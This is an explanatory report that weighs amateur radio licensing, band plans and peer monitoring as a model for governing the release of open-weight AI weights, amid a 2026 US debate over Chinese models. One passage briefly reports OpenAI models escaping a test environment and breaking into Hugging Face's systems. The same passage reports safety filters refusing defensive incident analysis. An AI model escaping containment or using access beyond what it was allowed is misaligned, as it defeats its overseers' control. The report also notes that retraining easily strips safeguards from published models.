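# Amateur radio licensing and voluntary band plans as a model for governing the release of open-weight AI models

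## Open-weight models, radio licences and the question they share

Amateur radio is a non-commercial service in which private people transmit, for interest and practice, on frequencies that governments reserve for them. Each operator earns a personal licence by examination. Voluntary plans set out who uses which frequencies, and operators watch and correct one another, backed by a state regulator. An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Governments are still arguing over who may publish such models and on what conditions. Amateur radio could be a pattern for these rules, because states have long let private people operate radio equipment that can disturb others without supervising each operator.

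### Kimi K3 and the reaction in Washington

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), it was the largest open-weight model so far. Developers anywhere, including in the United States, could now use, copy, modify and distribute it (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Until that day, K3 had been available only through Moonshot's own servers. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. On the day the weights were published, the software developer Willison (2026) counted seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them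 at Moonshot's price.

Officials in Washington had begun to react before the weights were released. In 2025 parts of the Trump administration had worked on several ways to keep Chinese open models out of American companies, and K3 revived the effort, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department had circulated draft supply-chain rules and considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a government licence. The White House had considered an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for a breach. Security agencies had considered an advisory to discourage use. Officials wary of regulation blocked all these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

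In the week before the release, an accusation of theft added to the worry about security. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The administration was still defending open-weight models in general, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) pointed out, so its complaint was more about China and copying than about publication itself. Both the accusation and the security worry had weak points. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubted that distillation was the full explanation and cited an OpenAI executive who agreed. A joint evaluation by the British and American government AI institutes found K3 significantly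 worse at hacking than other leading models.

Industry also pushed back. On 24 July Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other US companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, described it as a call for American leadership in a field that China dominates. OpenAI later added its name, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarised a New York Times account of the government's response. The president's chief of staff and two cabinet secretaries had privately debated sanctions, a blacklist and even a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but after the outcry they backed off and turned to making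 American models more competitive. One former Commerce official told the newspaper that the fight was mostly about money and market power.

By early August, the administration had a framework under which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework is voluntary and that an explicit clause prevents it from restricting open models after their release. Chinese models remained a separate and unresolved matter. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation.

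### What publishing weights allows

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the weights, a fairly small amount of ordinary software and a large enough computer can run the model. Most users never handle the weights. They type into an app, or their programs send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can read each request, refuse it, close the account, and change or withdraw the model overnight. These powers depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself.

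Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model without telling anyone, alter it, and pass on the result. The altered model is called a derivative. Developers make derivatives by training the model further on new examples, merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit on smaller machines. As Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, further training can also strip out, often easily, the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and the original developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This is why Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* judged that an outright US ban could be nearly impossible to enforce.

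Open weights often come with private conditions. Moonshot's terms for K3 require a business that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with the company before any commercial use if the business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. These terms are a copyright licence, which the model's owner writes and has to enforce. The release licence compared here with radio licensing would instead be a government's permission to publish the weights at all.

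Size also limits what a downloader can do. K3 is 1.56 terabytes, far more than a home computer can load into memory, so in practice only companies, well-funded institutions and customers of hosting firms run it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* argues that the contrast between a closed model on someone else's server and an open model in one's own data centre is becoming less useful, because so many businesses now rent open models as a managed service. A hosting firm can see its customers' requests much as a developer would. Private use on private hardware is the hard case for governance, and it is common among smaller models. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters, many of which run on a good laptop, account for about three quarters of downloads in the data from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

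### Who publishes them and who uses them

Publishers mostly distribute weights through a model hub, a website that stores the files and lets anyone download them. The American company Hugging Face runs the largest. A typical entry, such as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the files, a licence, a description of the model and a few lines of code for loading it. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. The 200 most popular models account for about half of all downloads, and roughly half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each.

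Most of the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. The main Chinese publishers are Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, led the field, and Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, led among American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six. Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also published weights.

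Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. These figures are rough because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download. The Chinese lead is still probably real, since usage data from OpenRouter have moved the same way.

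Large laboratories publish only some of the open-weight models. Independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt someone else's model and upload the result, accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. In 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, and developers were adding roughly 180 to 210 a day. A licence to publish weights could cover a dozen companies or many thousands of people, depending on whether it extended to derivatives.

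The users are as varied as the publishers. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, and researchers and hobbyists use the same files. They choose open weights because the models are cheaper and adaptable, and because confidential data never has to leave their own machines. Uren recounts an example from Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into the company's systems. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, safety filters blocked the work because the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on their own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The lack of an outside filter would have helped an intruder just as much as it helped them.

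### Spectrum, interference and permission

Radio presented governments with a related problem more than a century ago. A transmitter sends out electromagnetic waves at a chosen frequency, and a receiver tunes to that frequency to pick up the signal. The range of usable frequencies is called the radio spectrum. Interference occurs when two stations within reach of the same receiver transmit on the same frequency at the same time. The listener then hears either the stronger signal or an unintelligible jumble of both. A careless operator can unknowingly ruin a conversation between strangers or drown out a ship's distress call. The interference ends when the operator stops transmitting, and the spectrum is then as usable as before.

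In the early 1900s, ships, naval stations and hobbyists in the United States shared the airwaves with hardly any rules. Congress required licences for stations and operators in 1912, a few months after the sinking of the *Titanic* drew attention to radio at sea. The law proved too weak for broadcasting. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Commerce Department could not make stations keep to their assigned frequencies, and broadcasters began changing frequency and raising their power as they liked. Reception worsened, and in 1927 Congress replaced the law with a stricter one.

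A licence here means conditional permission that the issuer can withdraw. Withdrawing a radio licence is effective because operating is a continuing activity. Someone who loses a licence must stop transmitting or break the law with each new transmission, and each transmission reveals that someone is on the air. Publishing weights, however, is a single act. If a government revoked a release licence a month later, copies would still be in circulation.

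### Four things a rule can attach to

Rules in both fields can apply to the person, the equipment or model, its use, or a shared resource.

| The rule attaches to | In amateur radio | With released weights |
|---|---|---|
| The person | An examination and a personal licence | A licence for those who publish weights, or for those who download them |
| The equipment or model | Limits on a transmitter's stray emissions | Safety tests, or removal of dangerous abilities, before publication |
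| The act of use | Limits on power; a duty to transmit one's call sign, the station's public identifier | Liability for companies that host a model; criminal law on hacking |
| The shared resource | Division of the spectrum, by law and by voluntary band plans | No obvious counterpart |

The plans Washington considered in 2025 and 2026 fall in the first three rows. An Entity List designation applies to a company, the proposed liability rule to hosting, and the pre-release review to models, though only closed ones. None would have applied to a person who already had the weights on a private machine.

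The comparison is weakest in the last row. Two people can run K3 at the same time without interfering with each other, and copying the model does not use it up. If anything is held in common, it is the safety of people and computer systems that a misused model could harm, and nobody can divide that into bands and assign them. Model hubs and cloud computing are closer to something a regulator could manage, but they are private businesses, and they matter as chokepoints, where a government can make a few firms apply a rule to everyone else.

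The question is whether graded licences and voluntary norms among publishers and users could govern the release of model weights. Under such licences, anyone might publish a small model, but publishing a more capable one would require a higher class of licence and proof of greater competence. Published work on AI mentions the comparison with amateur radio only in passing. The best-known borrowing from radio is a warning about "pirate AI" by Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, and it concerns unlicensed operators more than the amateur service. Most of the detailed comparison between radio rules and AI rules is therefore inferred from how each field works.

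Supporters of licensing hold that permission to release a model should depend on what it can do and who is releasing it, with shared norms covering what law cannot specify. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* comes close to this position. It would make market access for every model, including open-weight ones, conditional on passing safety tests, but it sets no condition on the publisher's competence. Opponents hold that licensing would entrench a few large companies and push publication abroad while the weights kept circulating.

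Others would restrict the model rather than its users, by removing its most dangerous abilities before release. Moonshot did some of this with K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights in November, it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of this frank and unusual for a product launch, but added that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights were published.

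## How amateur radio combines examinations, legal limits and band plans

In the early 1900s, American hobbyists built transmitters from published instructions, and their signals interfered with the Navy's. Members of Congress introduced dozens of radio bills between 1902 and 1912. Nearly all failed, in part because the Marconi Company opposed them, hoping that interference would push the Navy to buy better equipment. According to Make:'s *Unleash The Amateurs*, a magazine history of the period, legislators then gave up on eliminating the amateurs and restricted them instead. The Radio Act of 1912 confined them to wavelengths below 200 metres, which both professionals and amateurs thought mostly useless. Ships used 450 to 600 metres. More than 5,000 amateur and private stations, roughly half of those thought to exist, obtained licences in the first full year.

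The shorter waves turned out to reach around the world, and amateurs still have the use of some of those frequencies. In 1914 the inventor Hiram Percy Maxim started the American Radio Relay League (ARRL) to pass messages over long distances from station to station. The ARRL is now the national association and publishes band plans, coordinates examinations and lobbies for amateurs in Washington.

Amateur radio rules come from several levels. Governments agree at conferences of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, on which kinds of radio service may use which frequencies. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) turns those agreements into national law and sets the conditions for amateurs in *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service* of the Code of Federal Regulations. Amateurs settle the rest among themselves. Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues compare Part 97 to a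 club's constitution in *Polycentric Governance in the US Amateur-Radio Community*, because it fixes who may join and the broad limits on what members may do. Their analysis draws on Elinor Ostrom's theory of how communities manage shared resources.

### Earning a licence

Only a person can hold an operator licence, and each person can hold only one. A club gets a station licence through a trustee who already has a personal licence. Anyone who passes the examination may apply, except a representative of a foreign government. The FCC issues new licences in three operator classes, each with a harder examination than the last. The requirements below come from Part 97, and the counts are from ARRL (2026), which compiled them from the FCC's public files up to 10 April.

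| Operator class | Written examination | What it opens | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions, 26 to pass | All amateur bands above 50 MHz; parts of four shortwave bands, three of them for Morse code only | 361,436 |
| General | A further 35 questions, 26 to pass | Most amateur frequencies below 50 MHz as well | 184,911 |
| Amateur Extra | A further 50 questions, 37 to pass | Every amateur frequency | 157,889 |
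| Novice and Advanced | No longer open to new applicants | Older privileges, which holders keep | 31,068 |

For each examination, the organisers must publish a pool of questions at least ten times as large as the test and draw every question from it. The Technician pool in force since 1 July 2026 has 409 questions, according to ARRL's *New Technician Question Pool Takes Effect July 1* (2026). Candidates can study all of them in advance, so a pass shows preparation more than deep understanding. In the version of the test that Bustamante and colleagues examined, nine of the 35 questions dealt with FCC rules and operating procedures, and the rest covered subjects such as circuits, antennas, radio waves and electrical safety. The examination therefore makes every newcomer learn some of the community's rules, and Bustamante and colleagues treat a licence as acceptance of its terms as well as permission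 to transmit.

Volunteers run the examinations. Each session needs at least three examiners, who may recover their expenses but may not be paid. Examiners must be adults, hold a sufficiently high class of licence and have never had a licence suspended or revoked, and they may not examine relatives. Coordinating organisations such as ARRL accredit the examiners, check the results and send them to the FCC. The FCC can re-examine anyone and cancel the licence of a person who fails or does not turn up. The government therefore gets a national testing system at little cost and can still check the volunteers' work.

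A licence normally lasts ten years. To renew it, the holder applies and pays a fee but takes no new examination, so someone who passed decades ago can still transmit without having studied any rule introduced since. On 3 December 2026 the FCC ordered the fee for a new or renewed licence to rise from $35 to $45, the first increase since it introduced the fee in 2022. According to ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026), the new amount takes effect thirty days after official publication.

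In April 2026 individuals held 735,304 active licences, about half of them in the Technician class. Bustamante and colleagues gave a total of 776,182 for 2022, so the number has fallen by about 5% in four years. Technician licences fell by 8%, while Extra licences grew by 2%. Licence counts measure activity imperfectly, because a licence lasts ten years whether or not its holder ever transmits.

### Britain's ladder of power

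Britain also has three licence classes, called Foundation, Intermediate and Full. Ofcom, the communications regulator, overhauled their terms in *Updating the amateur radio licensing framework* (2023), after a consultation that drew 1,443 responses, and planned to apply the new conditions from February 2024. Foundation licensees may use up to 25 watts in most bands, and Intermediate licensees up to 100. Full licensees may use up to 1,000 watts in bands where amateurs have first claim. The reform also let Foundation licensees build their own equipment and use two higher-frequency bands at up to 2 watts. Unlike American licences, British ones last for life, though holders must periodically confirm their details.

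Under the reform, amateurs may hold only one personal licence and must give up the lower one as they advance. About 78% of respondents agreed. Some objectors wanted to keep a second call sign for training, so that a mistake on the air would not tarnish their main one. This suggests that amateurs see their call sign as carrying their reputation, and a sanction that affects a person's reputation can work without a fine.

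In the United States, General and Extra operators have the same general power limit of 1,500 watts, and even a Technician may use that much on some bands above 50 MHz. Passing the Extra examination adds 500 kilohertz of shortwave spectrum, in segments that General operators may not use. American operators thus earn access to more frequencies through further study, while each British grade is tied more closely to how strongly a station can disturb others. A release licence that allowed more capable AI models at each grade would resemble the British system more than the American one.

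### What the law fixes

Part 97 divides the amateur bands by operator class and by type of transmission, such as Morse code, data or voice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, "No frequency will be assigned for the exclusive use of any station", and licensees must cooperate in choosing channels. In some bands amateurs are secondary users, who must not interfere with stations that have first claim and must accept interference from them. Amateurs may not exceed 1,500 watts and must use the minimum power a conversation needs. Emergency communications take priority on every frequency.

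Every transmission must be traceable to someone. A station has to send its call sign at the end of each communication and at least every ten minutes during it. Anyone who hears the call sign can look up the licence in the FCC's public database and check whether the operator's class covers the frequency in use. ARRL's volunteer monitors, who help the FCC find violations, depend on this. Each station also needs a control operator, a licensed person responsible for what it transmits. If that person is not the station's owner, both are equally responsible.

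Amateurs may not send "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning", which keeps their traffic open to any listener with suitable equipment. The ban depends on purpose, so computer codes are lawful if the technique is publicly documented. There are also exceptions. For example, an operator may encrypt the commands that control a satellite, since otherwise any listener could learn to steer it. Part 97 also forbids communication for pay or for an employer's business, with narrow exceptions.

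The law is much less strict about the equipment. An amateur may build or modify a transmitter without FCC approval of the design, though it must meet limits on stray emissions. A manufacturer selling amplifiers to amateurs usually does need certification. Bustamante and colleagues contrast this with the unlicensed bands that Wi-Fi uses, where users don't need to know the rules because their devices comply with them. In amateur radio, where people take their equipment apart, the FCC relies on the operator's knowledge instead. Users can alter open-weight models just as readily.

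Where no specific rule applies, Part 97 requires a station to operate "in accordance with good engineering and good amateur practice". It does not define the phrase, which lets the FCC deal with conduct that nobody foresaw but leaves operators unsure what is prohibited.

In 2003 two amateurs asked the FCC to set numerical limits on how much spectrum a voice transmission may occupy on most shortwave frequencies. They proposed 2.8 kilohertz for single sideband, the usual and more spectrum-efficient form of voice transmission. They complained that some operators deliberately transmitted wide signals to keep other stations away during crowded contests, while others were experimenting with high-fidelity sound. The FCC had written to several of these operators without stating what width was acceptable, and the petitioners wanted a clear basis for enforcement. Most commenters opposed the petition,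 some because fixed limits could obstruct new techniques.

The FCC's *Rulemaking under Part 97 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2004) rejected the petition for a numerical bandwidth limit. Existing rules already forbade a signal wider than necessary "in accordance with good amateur practice", and the agency thought this enough to deal with abuse. It also wanted to leave room for technical experiment, which is among the service's stated purposes. The petitioners had a reasonable concern about certainty, since an operator who got a warning letter still had no figure to comply with. But a limit that suited the equipment of 2004 might have excluded better technology later.

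### Band plans and why operators follow them

The law divides the bands coarsely. People chatting across town, contest operators, emergency networks and others listening for a faint station on another continent may all share a segment open to voice. A band plan recommends frequencies for each use. ARRL writes plans for the United States. The International Amateur Radio Union, a federation of national societies, has plans for each of three world regions, including Region 2, which covers the Americas. Local plans also matter on the higher bands, where signals travel less far.

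Because a plan is not law, amateurs can change it without waiting for a government. ARRL has described a procedure in which the member societies review the shortwave plan for Region 2 every three years, and ARRL also updates its own plans. In the 2004 order, the FCC cited this flexibility as a reason for leaving the planning to amateurs, who can "reallocate" frequencies as new activities emerge and old ones fade. Changing the law can take far longer. The FCC's *Implementation of the Final Acts of the World Radiocommunication Conference* (2026) amended the American rules in January 2026 to carry out decisions that governments had made in 2015, including some on amateur radio.

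As Bustamante and colleagues note, band plans are guidance that operators have no obligation to follow, but the FCC has given them more weight than this suggests. In 1983 the head of its Private Radio Bureau said that operating against a widely accepted plan, and causing interference by doing so, "is not good amateur practice". On that reading, an operator who caused interference by ignoring a voluntary plan could be breaking the law.

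On 3 April 1998 ARRL tried to make this view official by asking the FCC to declare formally that operators should know and follow the plans for the bands they use. ARRL (1998) reported that the request also covered operation that "adversely affects" people following a plan, even if it did not cause interference. The FCC treated the request as a proposal for new rules, and many amateurs feared that ARRL or local coordinators would make plans with the force of law. In its *Rule request clarification* (1998), ARRL protested that adherence "should remain voluntary" and that a plan has only the force that amateurs give it by accepting it. This position was in some tension with ARRL's request that the FCC hold that amateurs who did not follow accepted plans fell short of a binding duty.

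The FCC dismissed the request in December 1999, saying the definition ARRL wanted would have the effect of "transforming voluntary band plans into de facto required mandates". Less than a year later, however, its special counsel for amateur enforcement, Riley Hollingsworth, invoked a band plan in a letter to an operator in Connecticut. He wrote that band plans were not mandatory, but that when an operator ignored one and harmful interference followed, the FCC would expect "very substantial justification" based on the section of Part 97 that requires operators to cooperate and follow good amateur practice. "You can't possibly have a rule for every circumstance," Hollingsworth told The ARRL Letter (*FCC Reaffirms importance of Frequency Coordination*, 2000).

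The FCC has declined to make ignoring a band plan an offence in itself. An amateur may lawfully ignore the plan on an empty band, but one who causes interference by doing so may get a letter from the FCC and must then justify the conduct. The letters are a quarter of a century old, but the FCC has kept the policy behind them. In 2016 an amateur asked it to keep digital repeaters 250 miles from existing analogue ones or give them separate frequencies. The FCC (2018) refused, as it had refused a similar suggestion in 2008, because the duty to cooperate and the ban on wilful interference already dealt with the problem.

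Band plans have force because Part 97 imposes general duties that a regulator can interpret in light of accepted custom, and because people who suffer interference know that something has gone wrong and can complain. A voluntary code for publishing AI weights would need equivalents of both to bind publishers in the same way.

### Coordinating repeaters

A repeater is a station, often on a hill or tall building, that receives a signal on one frequency and retransmits it on another so that people with small radios can talk over a much wider area. Two repeaters that share frequencies and have overlapping coverage can make each other useless, so volunteers in each region keep track of repeaters and recommend frequencies for new ones. Under Part 97, these frequency coordinators must be recognised by the local amateurs who are eligible to run repeaters, and the FCC does not appoint them.

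Frequency coordination is optional, and it does not confer ownership of a frequency. In a letter dismissing a petition about repeaters closed to outsiders, the FCC (2009) explained that the owner of a coordinated repeater may decide who uses it but has no control over the channel. Other amateurs may transmit there when the repeater is idle. Coordination does affect who must resolve interference between two repeaters. Their owners share the responsibility equally unless a coordinator has recommended one station's operation and not the other's, in which case the owner of the uncoordinated repeater has primary responsibility.

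The Connecticut letter concerned such a repeater. Its owner had coordination to receive on 144.65 MHz and transmit on 145.25 MHz, but he had apparently swapped the two, so the repeater was transmitting on the frequency on which coordinated repeaters in Massachusetts and New York received their users' signals. After the FCC wrote to him, he voluntarily took it off the air and applied for coordination.

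Other letters from 2001, preserved in The ARRL Letter and FCC records, show how much the FCC relied on coordinators. When two coordinated repeaters in Florida interfered with each other, the FCC declined to act and told the state's repeater council to decide which owner should make changes. In southern California, the owner of an uncoordinated repeater objected that the rival club had only a four-month test coordination. The FCC answered that any kind of coordination was enough, referred the case to its Los Angeles office and warned of fines that were normally around $7,500. In November it was still sending warnings to another operator on the same pair of frequencies, so even a clear rule and a threatened fine had not settled the matter quickly.

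A coordinator's decision did not always settle a dispute, though, because the legal preference for coordinated stations depended on the accuracy of the volunteers' records. In West Virginia, a regional association refused to coordinate a new repeater because it would probably interfere with a club's repeater in Ohio, and the club later complained. The FCC found that the association's own journal had listed the club's repeater as "unknown", a label for stations whose owners had been out of contact for at least three years. The new repeater's operators had also tried to reach the club and failed, and the FCC closed the case in their favour.

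### A voice call on the 40-metre band

Suppose a General-class operator in Ohio wants to talk by voice on the 40-metre band, which is named for its approximate wavelength and runs from 7.000 to 7.300 MHz in the Americas. The limits on operator class and type of transmission combine as follows.

| Frequencies (MHz) | May a General operator use voice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7.000–7.025 | No | Only Extra operators may transmit here at all |
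| 7.025–7.125 | No | General operators may send Morse code and data, but not voice |
| 7.125–7.175 | No | Voice is lawful, but only for Advanced and Extra operators |
| 7.175–7.200 | Yes | Open to General-class voice |
| 7.200–7.300 | Yes, with a condition | The operator must not disturb international broadcasters serving other regions, and must accept interference from them |

In Hawaii and Puerto Rico, the rules also allow voice from 7.075 to 7.100 MHz. In Ohio, the operator has 125 kilohertz to choose from. A single-sideband voice signal takes up about 2.7 kilohertz, so the segment has room for roughly 45 conversations at once.

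The whole signal must stay inside the permitted segment, which starts at 7.175 MHz. By convention, amateurs on this band transmit the sideband below the frequency on the dial, so with the dial at exactly 7.175 MHz, most of the operator's voice would fall in the part reserved for higher classes. The lowest safe setting is therefore about 7.178 MHz.

Within the lawful segment, a band plan adds little guidance for ordinary voice contacts. It can discourage casual conversation on the few frequencies where people with specialised interests gather, but the operator is free to call on any other frequency in the segment. No one owns a frequency by arriving first, but deliberate interference is unlawful, so the operator should listen before calling and move if a conversation is already in progress. The operator gives a call sign at least every ten minutes and uses no more power than the contact requires.

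On the 160-metre band (1.800 to 2.000 MHz), by contrast, General-class operators may legally use voice anywhere, and only the band plan separates voice from Morse code. ARRL's plan, as revised in 2001, recommended keeping single-sideband voice at or above 1.843 MHz. It therefore discouraged lawful voice use in the lowest 43 kHz of the band but not in the remaining 157 kHz.

In September 2001 the FCC wrote to three operators in Texas and Kansas after complaints that they had deliberately talked over Morse stations between 1.820 and 1.830 MHz. It acknowledged that band plans were voluntary, but it enclosed the complaints, asked for "substantial justification" and gave each man 20 days to reply.

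## How amateurs police one another, and how well it works

The FCC wrote to the three operators on 160 metres because people had complained about them. Enforcement on the amateur bands usually starts with a complaint from someone who happened to be listening. Amateurs turn to the FCC only when correcting one another has failed. This peer enforcement works well for honest mistakes but badly against people who mean to cause trouble.

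### From an overheard signal to a fine

An operator who hears a violation can say so on the air or refuse to talk to the offender. In 2013 the FCC warned a man in Tampa who had called a station on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, from a part of the band that his licence class did not cover. The operator on Kwajalein had turned him down and told him why. Trained volunteers were also listening, and the FCC cited their evidence in its letter, according to ARRL's *FCC Issues Warnings for Amateur Radio Infractions, Unlicensed Operations* (2013). Correcting people on the air can backfire. Bustamante and colleagues describe self-appointed "radio cops" who scold others on the spot, often on the frequency that a sought-after distant station is using, so the scolding itself causes interference.

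A listener can also write to ARRL. ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program* asks for the frequency, date, time, call signs and a description of the incident, along with the complainant's name and call sign. The reports go to Riley Hollingsworth, who wrote the Connecticut letter when he worked for the FCC and now runs the monitoring programme.

Trained volunteers, called Volunteer Monitors, gather the evidence. One lapse rarely justifies government action, so they try to establish a pattern. Hollingsworth, Mileshosky and colleagues (2018) planned the programme in *ARRL Official Observer Program Study Committee Final Report and Recommendations*. They wanted a month or more of observation, with recordings, times, frequencies and if possible a location. Monitors can find the location by direction finding, which means using a directional antenna to take bearings on the signal from two or more places.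 The bearings cross near the transmitter. Under the plan, monitors stay anonymous and never contact the suspect, because offenders had sometimes harassed volunteers in an earlier programme.

ARRL then sends the operator an advisory notice, which carries no penalty. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes the notice as an attempt to resolve the matter informally before the FCC intervenes. ARRL refers flagrant cases to the FCC, which gives them priority and lets ARRL bypass the ordinary online complaint system.

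The FCC's own enforcement escalates gradually. It can send a warning letter or a notice of violation, typically giving the operator 10 or 20 days to reply. It can then propose a fine, consider the operator's answer, and order payment. In one California case, agents traced music on 3.908 MHz to an amateur's house and noted that he did not give his call sign, according to ARRL's *FCC Notice of Violation Alleges Malicious Interference, Transmitting Music, Failure to Identify*. The FCC later proposed a $24,000 fine. He had apparently played recordings over a net, a scheduled on-air meeting, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *Ham Operator Faces Fine for Disruptions to WARFA Net*.

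Holding up a renewal takes less work. In 2021 ARRL sent a notice to an operator in Los Angeles for interfering with a repeater after its trustee had asked the operator to stop using it. It added that the FCC had received a request not to renew the operator's licence unless the case was resolved, according to ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021). This threat is strongest for operators whose licences are due for renewal soon.

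On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1, in a case about AT&T and Verizon, that an FCC fine does not conclusively settle a dispute and that the companies need not pay at once (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines*, 2026). A company that refuses to pay is entitled to a jury trial before the Justice Department can collect (Coats, *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*, 2026). The FCC uses the same kind of order against amateurs, so a determined offender could presumably make the government go to court to collect a few thousand dollars.

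### From Official Observers to Volunteer Monitors

ARRL's volunteers, called Official Observers, were monitoring the bands long before Congress gave them a legal role. Their programme ran for more than 85 years. The Communications Amendments Act of 1982 allowed the FCC to recruit and train licensed amateurs as unpaid monitors and to accept help from amateur organisations. The volunteers may detect improper transmissions, pass information to the FCC and issue advisory notices under its general direction, but the Act gives them no power to punish anyone.

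By 2017 the programme was struggling. ARRL had 744 Official Observers that March, but at the last count only about a quarter were filing their required monthly reports. Hollingsworth and colleagues described the volunteers as demoralised because the FCC could not follow up on their work. The agency had closed many field offices and cut its field staff. Even before those cuts, it had for years declined to use the volunteers' recordings directly as evidence, although agents could use them to decide when and where to listen.

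The same committee thought amateur radio needed very little government enforcement, as long as that enforcement was quick and visible. By its account, the FCC did almost no amateur enforcement in the years before 1998, and malicious interference grew rapidly as other operators copied offenders who went unpunished. The committee was arguing for more enforcement, and its chairman had once run amateur enforcement at the FCC, so its account is not neutral, though it does fit the FCC's practice of publishing its warning letters.

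The FCC proposed a replacement, and the two organisations signed an agreement in 2019. The Official Observer programme closed on 30 September that year. According to ARRL, a Volunteer Monitor must be an ARRL member, have held a licence for at least three years and have no history of FCC enforcement. Candidates go through training and at least one interview, and monitors serve three-year terms. The planners wanted 200 to 250 monitors, especially in places without an FCC field office. ARRL has since filled every position and stopped taking applications.

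Official Observers used to send notices themselves. All reports now go to ARRL headquarters, which issues the notices (CQ Newsroom, *ARRL Seeking Volunteer Monitors*, 2019). Under the committee's plan, headquarters also chooses the monitors, a job regional managers once did. The FCC gets fewer and better reports this way, but local amateurs have less say over who polices them.

### The record in numbers

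ARRL's reports for 2021 give the hours that volunteers spent listening.

| Month in 2021 | Shortwave (hours) | Higher frequencies (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,277 | 2,162 | 4,439 |
| March | 1,394 | 2,515 | 3,909 |
| October | 2,939 | 3,282 | 6,221 |

The March figures come from ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021). October's total was the highest since the programme began, but it equals only about eight people listening around the clock to more than twenty bands across a whole country. ARRL has been slow to publish newer figures. In mid-2026, the latest summary on its website was for January of that year, and the later months were listed as pending.

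The report that gave October's hours named 11 operators who had received notices. Five had transmitted voice signals 8 to 9 kilohertz wide, about three times the usual width. Three had operated outside their licence class, two had interfered with repeaters, and one had sent a distorted digital signal and then corrected it. ARRL referred one case to the FCC, and the FCC referred two to the volunteers. In January, about a dozen operators received notices, mostly for using frequencies outside their class or for problems with station identification.

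Sometimes many operators make the same mistake at once. After a contest in March 2021, 21 operators in 14 states received notices because their voice signals had spilled below 7.125 MHz, the bottom of the 40-metre voice segment. Another six received notices for operating on frequencies that the International Amateur Radio Union's regional emergency coordinator had set aside after an earthquake in Haiti, according to ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021). A polite letter is a sensible response to such errors, since most people who make them presumably want to operate properly.

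Peer pressure can fail against deliberate abuse. The undated appeal *FCC Call to Action* describes constant vulgarity, music, threats and racist language on 7.200 and 3.822 MHz from a few people who did not give call signs. When other amateurs confronted them, the behaviour got worse. The FCC asked amateurs to keep logs for about 30 days so that it could send one of its few field agents at the right time. In March 2025 agents from the New York office used direction finding to trace transmissions on 7.200 MHz, and six months later the agency cited an amateur in its *Notice of Violation* (2025). The allegations included unauthorised one-way transmissions and a refusal to let agents inspect the station, according to ARRL's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions* (2025).

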